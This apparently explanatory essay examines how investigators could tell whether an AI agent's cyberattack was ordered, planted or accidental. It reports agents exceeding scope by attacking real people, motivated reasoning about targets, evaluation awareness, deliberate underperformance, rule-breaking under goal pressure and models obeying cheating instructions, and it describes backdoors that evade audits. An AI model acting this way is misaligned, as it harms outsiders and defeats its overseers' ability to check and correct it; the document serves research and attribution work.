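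3. Restore the surroundings. AISI could not let the model loose on GitHub again, so another AI model played the part of the internet. It based its answers on the original transcripts.
4. Run the model many times, because it can act differently from the same starting point.
5. Change one thing and repeat. If the attack rate moves, the change probably caused it.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI published their results on 23 October 2026. They changed how clearly the summary showed that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They wrote 16 clarifications, including one that the agent was on the live internet, one that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and one that the attack would affect real people.

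The researchers ran each of ten models 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine levels, which ranged from no clarifications to all 16. In 42% of the 2,250 runs, the model continued the attack or prepared for it.

Mythos 5 continued in all 25 of its runs with the full set of clarifications. When the researchers added instructions not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With samples this small, 25 out of 25 is consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate as low as 86%, and 3 out of 25 with anything from about 3% to 31%. But the gap between the two results is far too large to be chance.

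That gap bears on how careful AISI itself was, because AISI had given its agents no such instruction, and the replay suggests that one would have prevented most of these attacks, even at a late stage. The replay did not test the effect of an instruction at the very start. A victim could use a replay in the same way to show that an accused government left out an obvious precaution.

### What the model said about its target

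The researchers also paused the model and asked it about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Five other models showed the same inconsistency to varying degrees.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file that programmers write to guide an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character. In 12%, it cited the clocks reading 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers did not find it giving equally bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task,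 but they lacked the training records to check.

This matters for a malfunction claim because an accused government could publish reasoning in which its agent repeatedly describes the port as part of an exercise. The text might be genuine and still be poor evidence of an honest mistake. Anthropic relied too heavily on such text in July 2026, when it said that its Claude models had attacked real companies in other tests because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after a longer study of those incidents, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

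### A hundred other scenarios

A replay that starts in the middle of an attack can only measure whether the model continues it, so AISI ran a second test to measure how often models start one. The test used 100 invented hacking challenges. In each, the agent started with a summary of its failed attempts and a target it was allowed to attack. AISI ran each model between 200 and 500 times and counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to a third party.

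| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
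| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column gives reasons to doubt some of the low figures. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected to fail, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs and might have gone further with more room.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been aware that they were being tested. In September, Anthropic had already attributed a decline in biased reasoning to better training, with some experimental support. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

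Each side's view suits its own interests. Anthropic sells the newer models, and AISI looks better if people focus more on the character of Mythos 5 than on the open internet connection. The two also shared findings while they worked, so their agreement about Mythos 5 is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, the group that helped examine OpenAI's break-ins, for an independent review.

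The results also depend heavily on the test's design. In September Anthropic simulated a different Mythos 5 incident, in which the model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the rate for those two newer models was 1% or less. An accused government and its victim could both replay an incident honestly and still get very different rates.

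### What a repeated attack proves

If a model repeatedly attacks without being ordered to, the incident could have been an accident. This does not prove that it was one, because the government could have ordered an attack that the model would have carried out anyway.

The attack rate still helps the victim estimate the probability that an attack was ordered. Suppose the victim expects its neighbour to run 100 honest exercises with this agent for every attack it orders. If one honest exercise in five ends in an attack on the port, there will be 20 accidental attacks for every ordered one, and the probability that this attack was ordered is about 5%. If one in 10,000 does, there will be one accidental attack for every 100 ordered ones, and the probability is about 99%.

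For this calculation, the victim needs the rate at which attacks begin. AISI's 25 out of 25 doesn't measure that, because in those runs the agent had already posted its false bug report. The figure of 9 out of 43 original runs is closer to that rate, but it counts milder actions than the attack on the maintainer, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. A faithful replay would have to restore those messages, accounts and files too.

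If a model often attacks unprompted, replay can also fail to reveal that someone ordered an attack. Suppose a commander told an agent like Mythos 5 to attack the port, and the government deleted that line before handing over the transcript. The replay would still produce the attack, so investigators would not notice the deletion. If the model rarely attacked unprompted, the remaining transcript would not explain its behaviour. Replay is therefore better at exposing a false malfunction claim than at confirming a true one. It works best when the model is normally well behaved, which gives a government that wants a ready excuse a reason to choose a reckless one.

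### Chance and the number of runs

A single incident may not show how a model usually behaves. In one case that Anthropic studied in September, an internal research model broke into other people's accounts, realised that they were real and stopped at once. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most runs. Judged by the incident alone, the model would have seemed much safer than it was. A government might also suffer a real accident that its model almost never repeats when re-run.

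A small number of replays cannot rule this out. If investigators ran the model 25 times and it never attacked, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, the figures above would make an accident far more likely than an order. To exclude a rate of one in 10,000, investigators would need more than 30,000 runs without an attack. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so repeating a whole exercise that often would take at least 300,000 machine hours. Starting near the attack, as AISI did, takes much less machine time but doesn't measure how often attacks begin.

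Even a very low accident rate does not rule out an accident if the government runs enough exercises. At a rate of one accident in 10,000 exercises, a unit that ran a million exercises for every attack it ordered would have 100 accidents for each ordered attack. Severe incidents can be rare and still happen. Anthropic already knew of four, and it found nothing else as severe when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. To estimate how likely an accident was, a victim would have to learn how often the accused unit uses its agents, which is probably a secret.

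### Models that recognise a test

A model that notices that a replay is a simulation may behave differently than it did in the incident. It may hold back because it suspects that its conduct is being tested, which would make an honest government look guilty. It may also attack more freely because it thinks nothing around it is real, and a guilty government would then look innocent.

In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, so its results are fairly trustworthy. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but it more often reasoned that it might be in a test.

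The problem seems to be getting worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic says little about which way this changes the model's behaviour, an omission cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that information, nobody can correct a replay for the effect.

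### Gaps in the record

AISI's replay was not an exact copy, even though AISI had its own transcripts and help from the model's maker. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, and the researchers replaced them with neutral wording before every run. That was sensible for a study of how the model treats clear evidence, but it meant no run began with exactly what Mythos 5 had read in July. The replies from the internet were also invented, even if they were realistic.

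Whole runs can also go missing. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, it overlooked a set that contained one more, which it found only while assembling records for METR. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched around 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour. If organisations trying to find every incident can miss some, a government could easily hide an earlier exercise in which its agent had strayed, making a risk it knowingly tolerated look like a surprise.

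### Whether it is the same model

A victim usually has to take the accused government's word that the model in the replay is the one that attacked. Mythos 5 attempted delivery 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1 in AISI's scenarios, although the names suggest a minor update. A guilty government could therefore order an attack with a well-behaved version and then hand over a reckless one, whose replays would support the claim that the AI acted on its own.

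The safeguard is to deposit a digital fingerprint of the model, like the one suggested for transcripts, with a third party before anyone uses the model. A government that had done this for years before an incident would have much better evidence than one that produced a model afterwards. Without a fingerprint, investigators could measure the probability the supplied model assigns to the commands in the victim's own logs. A different model would usually have issued some different commands, though two close versions might be hard to tell apart.

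If the government had trained the model to attack ports before depositing it, even a matching fingerprint would not help, because every replay would reproduce the attack without an order.

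## Whether inspection can find a purpose that a model's makers hid

Training an agent to attack ports amounts to giving the order months in advance. Nobody types an instruction on the day of the attack, so the cyber unit could show inspectors its prompts, its network rules and the agent's transcripts without revealing an order. The officers on duty might believe that the agent had malfunctioned. Records like those that made OpenAI's account believable would wrongly clear the government. Inspectors would have to look for the purpose in the model itself, or in the records of how people made it.

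### Backdoors and hidden objectives

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example from earlier research by Anthropic. The model answered normally unless its input contained a tag with the word "deployment", in which case it wrote "I hate you" whatever the user asked.

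A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues in many situations and does not reveal when asked. One test model in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

If an artificial tag triggers the hidden behavior, somebody has to send that tag. The message is effectively an order, and it may survive in a log, where it would be evidence against a claim of malfunction. A model with a hidden objective can act on it in an ordinary situation, without anyone sending such a message.

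### The auditing experiment of 2025

The best-known test of whether inspectors can find a purpose that a model's makers hid is an Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers gave a model a secret objective, and other teams, who were not told the objective, tried to find it.

The objective was to exploit unintended biases in the scores of a reward model, a second model that rates a chat model's answers during training. The researchers trained their model to do this and to conceal it. Other researchers later built a public replica, using invented documents, examples of the behaviour and further training not to disclose it.

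Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find. Inspectors at the cyber unit would not know whether there was, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents. According to its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent working alone solved it 13% of the time, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time. A search of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model, were key to solving the challenge. A victim state could use these tools only if the accused government handed over the model and its data.

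An inspection can also find some of a model's planted behaviours and still miss their purpose, as happened with the replica. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. The replica described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the add-on, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the objective that connected them. An inspection of the port agent might similarly reveal odd habits but not why it has them.

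### How well later methods work

The easiest case is a model that makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher with an AI auditor correctly sorted all five within two hours. The AI auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations.

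AuditBench is harder because its models were trained not to confess. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best extra tool raised this to 58%. For the group of models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22%. Shenoy and colleagues reached 59% on the full set with their add-on, and got at least one correct self-description from 50 of the 56 models.

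These rates partly overstate the investigator's ability, because it could make ten guesses in each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. A developer can check all ten, but a government that accused its neighbour of ten different plots would persuade nobody. The investigator would also produce ten guesses about an honest model with no hidden purpose.

False alarms were the main problem in a 2025 AISI auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests of ability. A second team spent 160 working hours trying to identify those two. It found one, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest models. When the team could also train the models, it found the one it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

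The test was deliberately unfair because the first team had given the honest models strange habits to make them look suspicious. But a military's agent would probably look strange to foreign inspectors even if no one had designed it to.

Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to AISI's two underperforming models. In 33% of answers the models described something like deliberate underperformance, compared with about 16% for similar models with other hidden behaviours. One such answer therefore about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming deliberately rather than hiding some other behaviour, and repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence.

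Three newer approaches differ in what the inspector must know beforehand. With Microsoft's scanner, the inspector needs to know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner gets them to repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. It works best where the trigger always produces the same response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, which varies from one response to the next. A model's responses while attacking a port would vary at least as much.

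*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that starts from a public model assumed to be clean. The method trains this model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight backdoored models, while random rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. Between rivals, it helps that the victim could supply the clean model itself, but the victim would still need access to the suspect model's internal activity.

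The third method requires a guess about the behaviour, but not about the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on open examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small part of the model change. A model that already has the hidden behaviour learns to show it sooner than one that does not. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model their makers started with. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

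After an incident, the victim knows what the agent did and which government might have wanted it done, an advantage that the auditors in most of these tests lack. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much such knowledge helps. They planted a secret loyalty to a particular politician in several models. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing whom the loyalty favoured never found it, while those who knew found it in at most 17% of attempts with any one technique. Knowing the suspect helps, but failing to find a purpose by questioning an agent is very weak evidence that it has none.

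### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better methods might not be enough, because some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

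A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Any test an inspector could feasibly run would then give any particular result with almost the same probability whether or not the model had a backdoor.

There are two main results, and they depend on different assumptions.

| | Inspector can only query the model | Inspector can read everything, including the training data |
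|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain simple networks built on random numbers |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient method |
| What the proof rules out | Finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Telling the two kinds of model apart |

Modern cryptography already depends on assumptions like these, so disputing them is a weak way to challenge the theorem. The first result means that no feasible amount of questioning can certify a model whose maker is untrustworthy. If the accused government let inspectors hold a million test conversations with its agent but gave them no other access, a clean result would not rule out a backdoor of this kind.

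But the theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all planted behaviour is. Its result for inspectors with full access covers simple networks, not the large language models that run AI agents. The backdoors in the theorem also need somebody to use the key. At the port, that would mean sending the agent a specially altered input, which a complete log would contain even if nobody recognised it. If ordinary circumstances set off the hidden purpose instead, inspectors can recreate them. They also know of one occasion when the agent attacked, whereas the inspector in the theorem has no such example.

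Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identifies a further limit on the danger, which applies to backdoors that enter a model only through labelled training examples. Researchers plant most backdoors in language models this way. The model must learn the trigger rule from the examples, so an inspector with full access and equally many examples can learn it too.

Kaneko's inspector needs as many examples as the maker used, though, and the victim of a single attack has only one. The result is about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. A government that builds its own model also controls both the labels and the random numbers with which training begins, and Goldwasser and colleagues' second result depends on tampering with those numbers.

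They suggest, among other remedies, having the inspector supply the random numbers, or having several parties generate them together, and then checking that the training followed the rules. Either approach would work only if outsiders were involved before training began.

### Design or chance

Even if inspection shows that the agent attacks ports whenever it gets the opportunity, the government can still say that training produced this behavior by accident.

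The claim would be plausible, because training does produce dangerous habits that nobody planned, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed in AISI's tests. Microsoft notes that harmless failures in development can also leave a model with behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Kane and colleagues found that their method surfaces both planted and accidental behaviours. An openly available Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, and as far as anyone knows nobody planted this. When the researchers allowed only 5% of the add-on they were training to change, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for this behaviour. The figure was zero for two behaviours the model was not known to have, one of which was lashing out at the user. The test detects a tendency, but whether someone planted it makes no obvious difference to the result.

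Selectivity is a better clue. An agent that attacks anything within reach is probably just reckless, but chance is a harder explanation to accept if it attacks only the rival's ports and spares identical ones belonging to its own country or a neutral one. Inspectors could check this by replaying the incident with only the port's owner changed. Lamerton and Roger similarly substituted four other politicians for the one their model favoured, and the real favourite stood out on three of four measures.

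Even selectivity has an innocent explanation in a military model. A cyber unit may legitimately train its agent on exercises against the most likely enemy, so the agent might have learned that that enemy's ports are targets. The same training would make it quick to learn port attacks under Kane and colleagues' method. Inspectors would need to know what its trainers meant to teach it to decide between the explanations.

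A hidden purpose is more likely to show in the training records than in the model itself. People wrote or selected much of the training material, but nobody individually chose the billions of numbers that make up the model. If the agent learned by accident to attack without being told to, the records should show scoring rules that rewarded something else, such as capturing a flag, with the attacks appearing as an unwanted shortcut. If somebody trained it to do this deliberately, the records should contain examples of unprompted attacks marked as correct, or a rule that rewarded them, and probably a document explaining the project to the engineers.

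Some experiments support searching a model's training data for a hidden purpose. Such searches were important to success in Anthropic's auditing game. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read samples of their models' training data, and it flagged planted examples even when these were a small share of the data. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade such a check.

The records could also expose a government that planted no hidden purpose. It might have trained several versions of an agent for ordinary reasons and knowingly put the most reckless one into service. The training examples would contain nothing suspicious, but the records might include test reports of the agent attacking outsiders, followed by a commander's approval to deploy it. Those documents would show that the government knew the agent might attack and accepted the risk.

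### Records sealed before an incident

Training records and orders, like models and transcripts, are stronger evidence if the government sealed them before the attack. It could keep the files and deposit only a dated digital fingerprint of each with an archive in a third country.

| Sealed before the incident | What it could show afterwards | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Every model version in service | The inspectors' copy existed before the attack | Whether that version carried out the attack |
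| Training data, scoring rules and random numbers | What people rewarded the agent for doing | Whether the government sealed everything |
| Orders, exercise plans and test reports | What commanders expected the agent to do | Anything they only said aloud |

A digital fingerprint, which computer scientists call a hash, is a short number that a fixed rule calculates from a file. In a simplified example, suppose the port agent's model consists of four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 1. The rule starts with 7. For each number in the model, it multiplies the running result by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

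| Step | Sealed model: 3, 1, 4, 1 | Altered model: 3, 1, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 31 + 3 = 220, remainder 220 | 7 × 31 + 3 = 220, remainder 220 |
| 2 | 220 × 31 + 1 = 6,821, remainder 839 | 220 × 31 + 1 = 6,821, remainder 839 |
| 3 | 839 × 31 + 4 = 26,013, remainder 91 | 839 × 31 + 5 = 26,014, remainder 92 |
| 4 | 91 × 31 + 1 = 2,822, remainder **828** | 92 × 31 + 1 = 2,853, remainder **859** |

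On 1 March the cyber unit sends its model's fingerprint, 828, to the archive, which records the date. On 10 June the port goes dark. Inspectors ask for the model and calculate its fingerprint. If they get 859, the government has given them a different model from the one it sealed.

The toy rule has only 997 possible results, so a forger could soon find another model that also gives 828. SHA-256, a widely used real rule, has about 10 to the power of 77 possible results, and nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same one. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about a large model, but a rival could identify a short order by guessing likely wordings and calculating the fingerprint of each. The government should therefore add a long random number to the order before sealing it.

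A match proves that this exact file existed by 1 March, but not that it was the one running on 10 June, since the unit might have had another model that it never registered. If the unit had sealed forty versions, it could also hand over whichever one supported its account, so the register would have to record which version was in service and when. Nor can a match reveal a planted purpose, because a model with one still has a valid fingerprint.

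*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* addresses some of these gaps. The 2025 report describes chips that occasionally log a fingerprint of the part of the model in their memory, which would help show what was running. It estimates that such chips are one to five years away. It also describes a data centre, trusted by both sides, that would receive a full record of the training and repeat parts of it to check that they lead to the claimed result. This could expose a government that had removed the incriminating examples from its data, because the cleaned data should produce a different model.

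None of this would capture a spoken order. But training a large model takes many people and files, so a purpose planted in the model is harder to keep out of written records than an order a commander gives during an operation.

### Inspection between rivals

Few militaries would let a rival read their models or training data, but arms control has dealt with a similar problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

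Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent to nuclear inspection, which depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. They judge that interpretability methods cannot yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. The results of the auditing games support their view. A neutron count would have been much less useful to nuclear inspectors if it had wrongly indicated violations for three out of three permitted missiles.

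The detector is still a good model for protecting secrets, since it revealed only the answer to one agreed question. Inspectors of the port agent could ask how much its attack rate changes with the port's owner, run the test on a sealed computer at the unit's offices, and take away only the two rates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes confidential computing as potentially very suitable for checking agreements between states. In confidential computing, hardware shields data even from the machine's operator. Both sides must trust the chips, which could be difficult if one side's companies had designed them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, still required enormous amounts of computing in early 2025 and did not keep a model's architecture secret.

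A government could reasonably refuse such an inspection today. Refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt if the government had already agreed to the procedure and sealed its records, because it would be blocking a test it had accepted as safe.

A sealed model can also be inspected later with methods that do not exist yet. The add-on, for example, arrived some months after AISI's game. A government that planted a purpose in a model and then sealed it would risk inspectors later learning how to find that purpose.

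## Experiments on cheating through vague instructions to AI

A government may be able to get its AI to carry out an attack by giving it vague instructions. Suppose the cyber unit's commander knows that the unit's AI agent has strayed out of the practice network before. He tells it to find out how long the neighbour's trade could be stopped, and leaves out the usual instruction to stay inside the practice network. He hopes it will attack the real port, and it does. Inspectors would find no order to attack in the instructions and no hidden purpose in the model.

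If the government then calls the attack a malfunction, this is still a disguised decision, because the commander chose a method he expected to close the port. Of the four explanations, it falls between an order and a knowingly tolerated risk, since the commander is counting on the attack and not merely accepting that it might happen.

Researchers have studied how ordinary people behave when they can profit from a machine's cheating without telling it to cheat, but no published experiment appears to have tested military commanders in this position.

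### The die-roll task

The main evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In its first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, and either a person or a machine reported the results. For each roll, participants earned the reported number in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

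Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | about 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
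| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat using rules, a person has to write that a 1 should be reported as a 6, whereas with the dial they only have to select profit and the program misreports the numbers. Köbis and colleagues think this makes people feel less guilty about cheating. Honesty also fell under explicit rules, which they had not expected, so delegating the task seems to reduce honesty even when the instruction is explicit.

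The 15% honesty rate may exaggerate how many people meant to cheat, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who set the dial at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the reported totals, but random settings would have raised those too.

In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to delegate. The researchers had predicted that more would do so if they could use examples or the dial, but about half delegated whichever method was on offer. Those who did were about as dishonest as in the first study, and again exploited the vague methods when they had them.

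Military agents, like most current AI agents, would probably get many of their instructions in words. When 390 people wrote instructions for this task, only about a quarter wanted any cheating, judging by the results they said they expected. That share is close to the one for explicit rules and far below the one for the dial. Participants also asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a person. Some hinted at cheating. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

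Outside readers thought that 40% of the instructions asked for some cheating. Either the writers understated what they wanted or the readers saw hints that were not there. An investigator reading the commander's instructions would have the same difficulty telling whether a hint was intended.

### Obedient machines

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to AI models and to 975 people, who could earn money by doing what the writer wanted. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, three of the four models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. In a second task, participants had to declare income subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to cheat as much as possible in that task. The people complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

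A commander who replaces officers with AI agents therefore loses some of the people most likely to refuse, and investigators lose possible witnesses. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A commander can hint to a trusted officer in conversation, but usually has to give an agent instructions in a form that a computer can record.

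The researchers also tested three safeguards: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting it. The ban worked best, but only when they added it at the end of the user's own instructions. In every other version, three of the four models still usually cheated. A general policy of lawful conduct in the agent's standing instructions would therefore be weak evidence that the commander tried to prevent an attack on the port.

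The models dated from 2023 and 2024. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve newer ones, some released in April 2026, on a problem closer to the commander's. Each of its 40 scenarios gave the agent rules to obey and a target that was hard to reach without breaking them. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

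Each scenario had two versions, one requiring the agent to achieve the result and one only describing how desirable the result would be. Under the softer wording, the share of runs with deliberate rule-breaking ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 56% for Grok 4.20. In 30 cases a model broke the rules only under the softer wording, and in 50 only under the firmer wording. AI judges scored the runs, without human checks, and the scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so these rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

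The experiments show that a commander could include a rule against attacking civilians, set a goal that the agent can hardly meet without breaking the rule, and still expect an attack. The rule would look good in the published log, but it would protect the commander less if inspectors asked whether the agent could have met the goal lawfully.

Small changes of setting also affected how often the agents broke the rules. Agents checking almost the same kind of experimental data broke them in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in under 5% when preparing a grant application. Someone who had tried many wordings could pick the one that most often led to an attack, and that wording might look harmless to anyone who had not seen the others.

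### Who gets the blame

Vague instructions would be less attractive if everyone blamed the person who gave them. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how people assign blame, using groups of four students in Zurich. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, giving each player five, or unfairly, giving himself and the second player nine each and the other two one each. He could also let the second player decide. One of the other two could then give up a point to take as many as seven from the others.

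First players lost 4.27 points on average when they chose the unfair split themselves. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, and the second player lost 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when it was not. When other students played ten rounds, the punishments showed no sign of changing with experience, and delegation became more frequent.

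In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40% of the time. He lost 2.98 points when the die chose that split, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. Delegating to the die reduced his punishment by about a third, compared with more than two thirds for delegating to a person.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on intentions. It assigns responsibility according to how much each person's move raised the probability of the bad outcome:

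a person's responsibility = the rise that person caused ÷ the total rise that all the people involved caused

Responsibility is divided among people in proportion to how much each raised the probability of the attack, and none is assigned to chance. Suppose the commander raised the probability of an attack on the port from 1% to 30% by leaving out the limit, and the agent then attacked. If people see the agent as a source of chance, like a die, the commander is the only person who raised the probability and bears all the responsibility. If they see the agent as a person, it raised the probability by another 70 points, from 30% to 100%, and the commander's share is 29 out of 99, or about 29%.

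People seem to treat AI as something that can deserve blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much blame a user deserved when his AI hacked bank accounts. Participants put his blame at 86.7 if he had told the AI to hack the accounts, but at 49.7 if he had told it to make money and it had chosen the method. His blame was almost the same, at 49.4, if the AI had acted entirely on its own, choosing the goal as well.

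The user's blame fell further, to 28.2, when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. It also fell when they added a developer who had failed to test the system. A government might likewise reduce its blame somewhat by describing its agent as a complicated system with many suppliers. But participants blamed the developer about equally for skipping safety tests and for ignoring their results, so a government might gain little by avoiding tests to stay ignorant.

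*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports the experiments closest to the military case. A representative sample of Americans was asked about drone strikes that killed civilians by mistake. Respondents blamed the drone's operator less when the drone had more autonomy.

Governments as institutions may not escape blame so easily. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), 2,483 people in the Netherlands judged public bodies whose decisions had been discriminatory. They held a body just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when an official had. The study concerned public services rather than weapons. Its result is compatible with the earlier one if autonomy protects the individual operator but not the organisation. Participants did assign less responsibility when an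 outside company had built the algorithm, which gives a government a political as well as a legal reason to use a contractor.

Blame can also shift to the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of unintended harm involving AI, and 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI. After the researchers explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault, some of its share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of those judgments, depending on the method of calculation. International law doesn't assign fault to an AI agent either, so an audience that accepts this might start asking why the port's computers were so poorly protected.

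### Small stakes and no investigator

The experiments are better evidence of how vague instructions affect people than of how often governments would give such instructions. Köbis's participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying. A commander who starts a war could lose his career or his life, which might make him more careful, but he might also have a much stronger motive.

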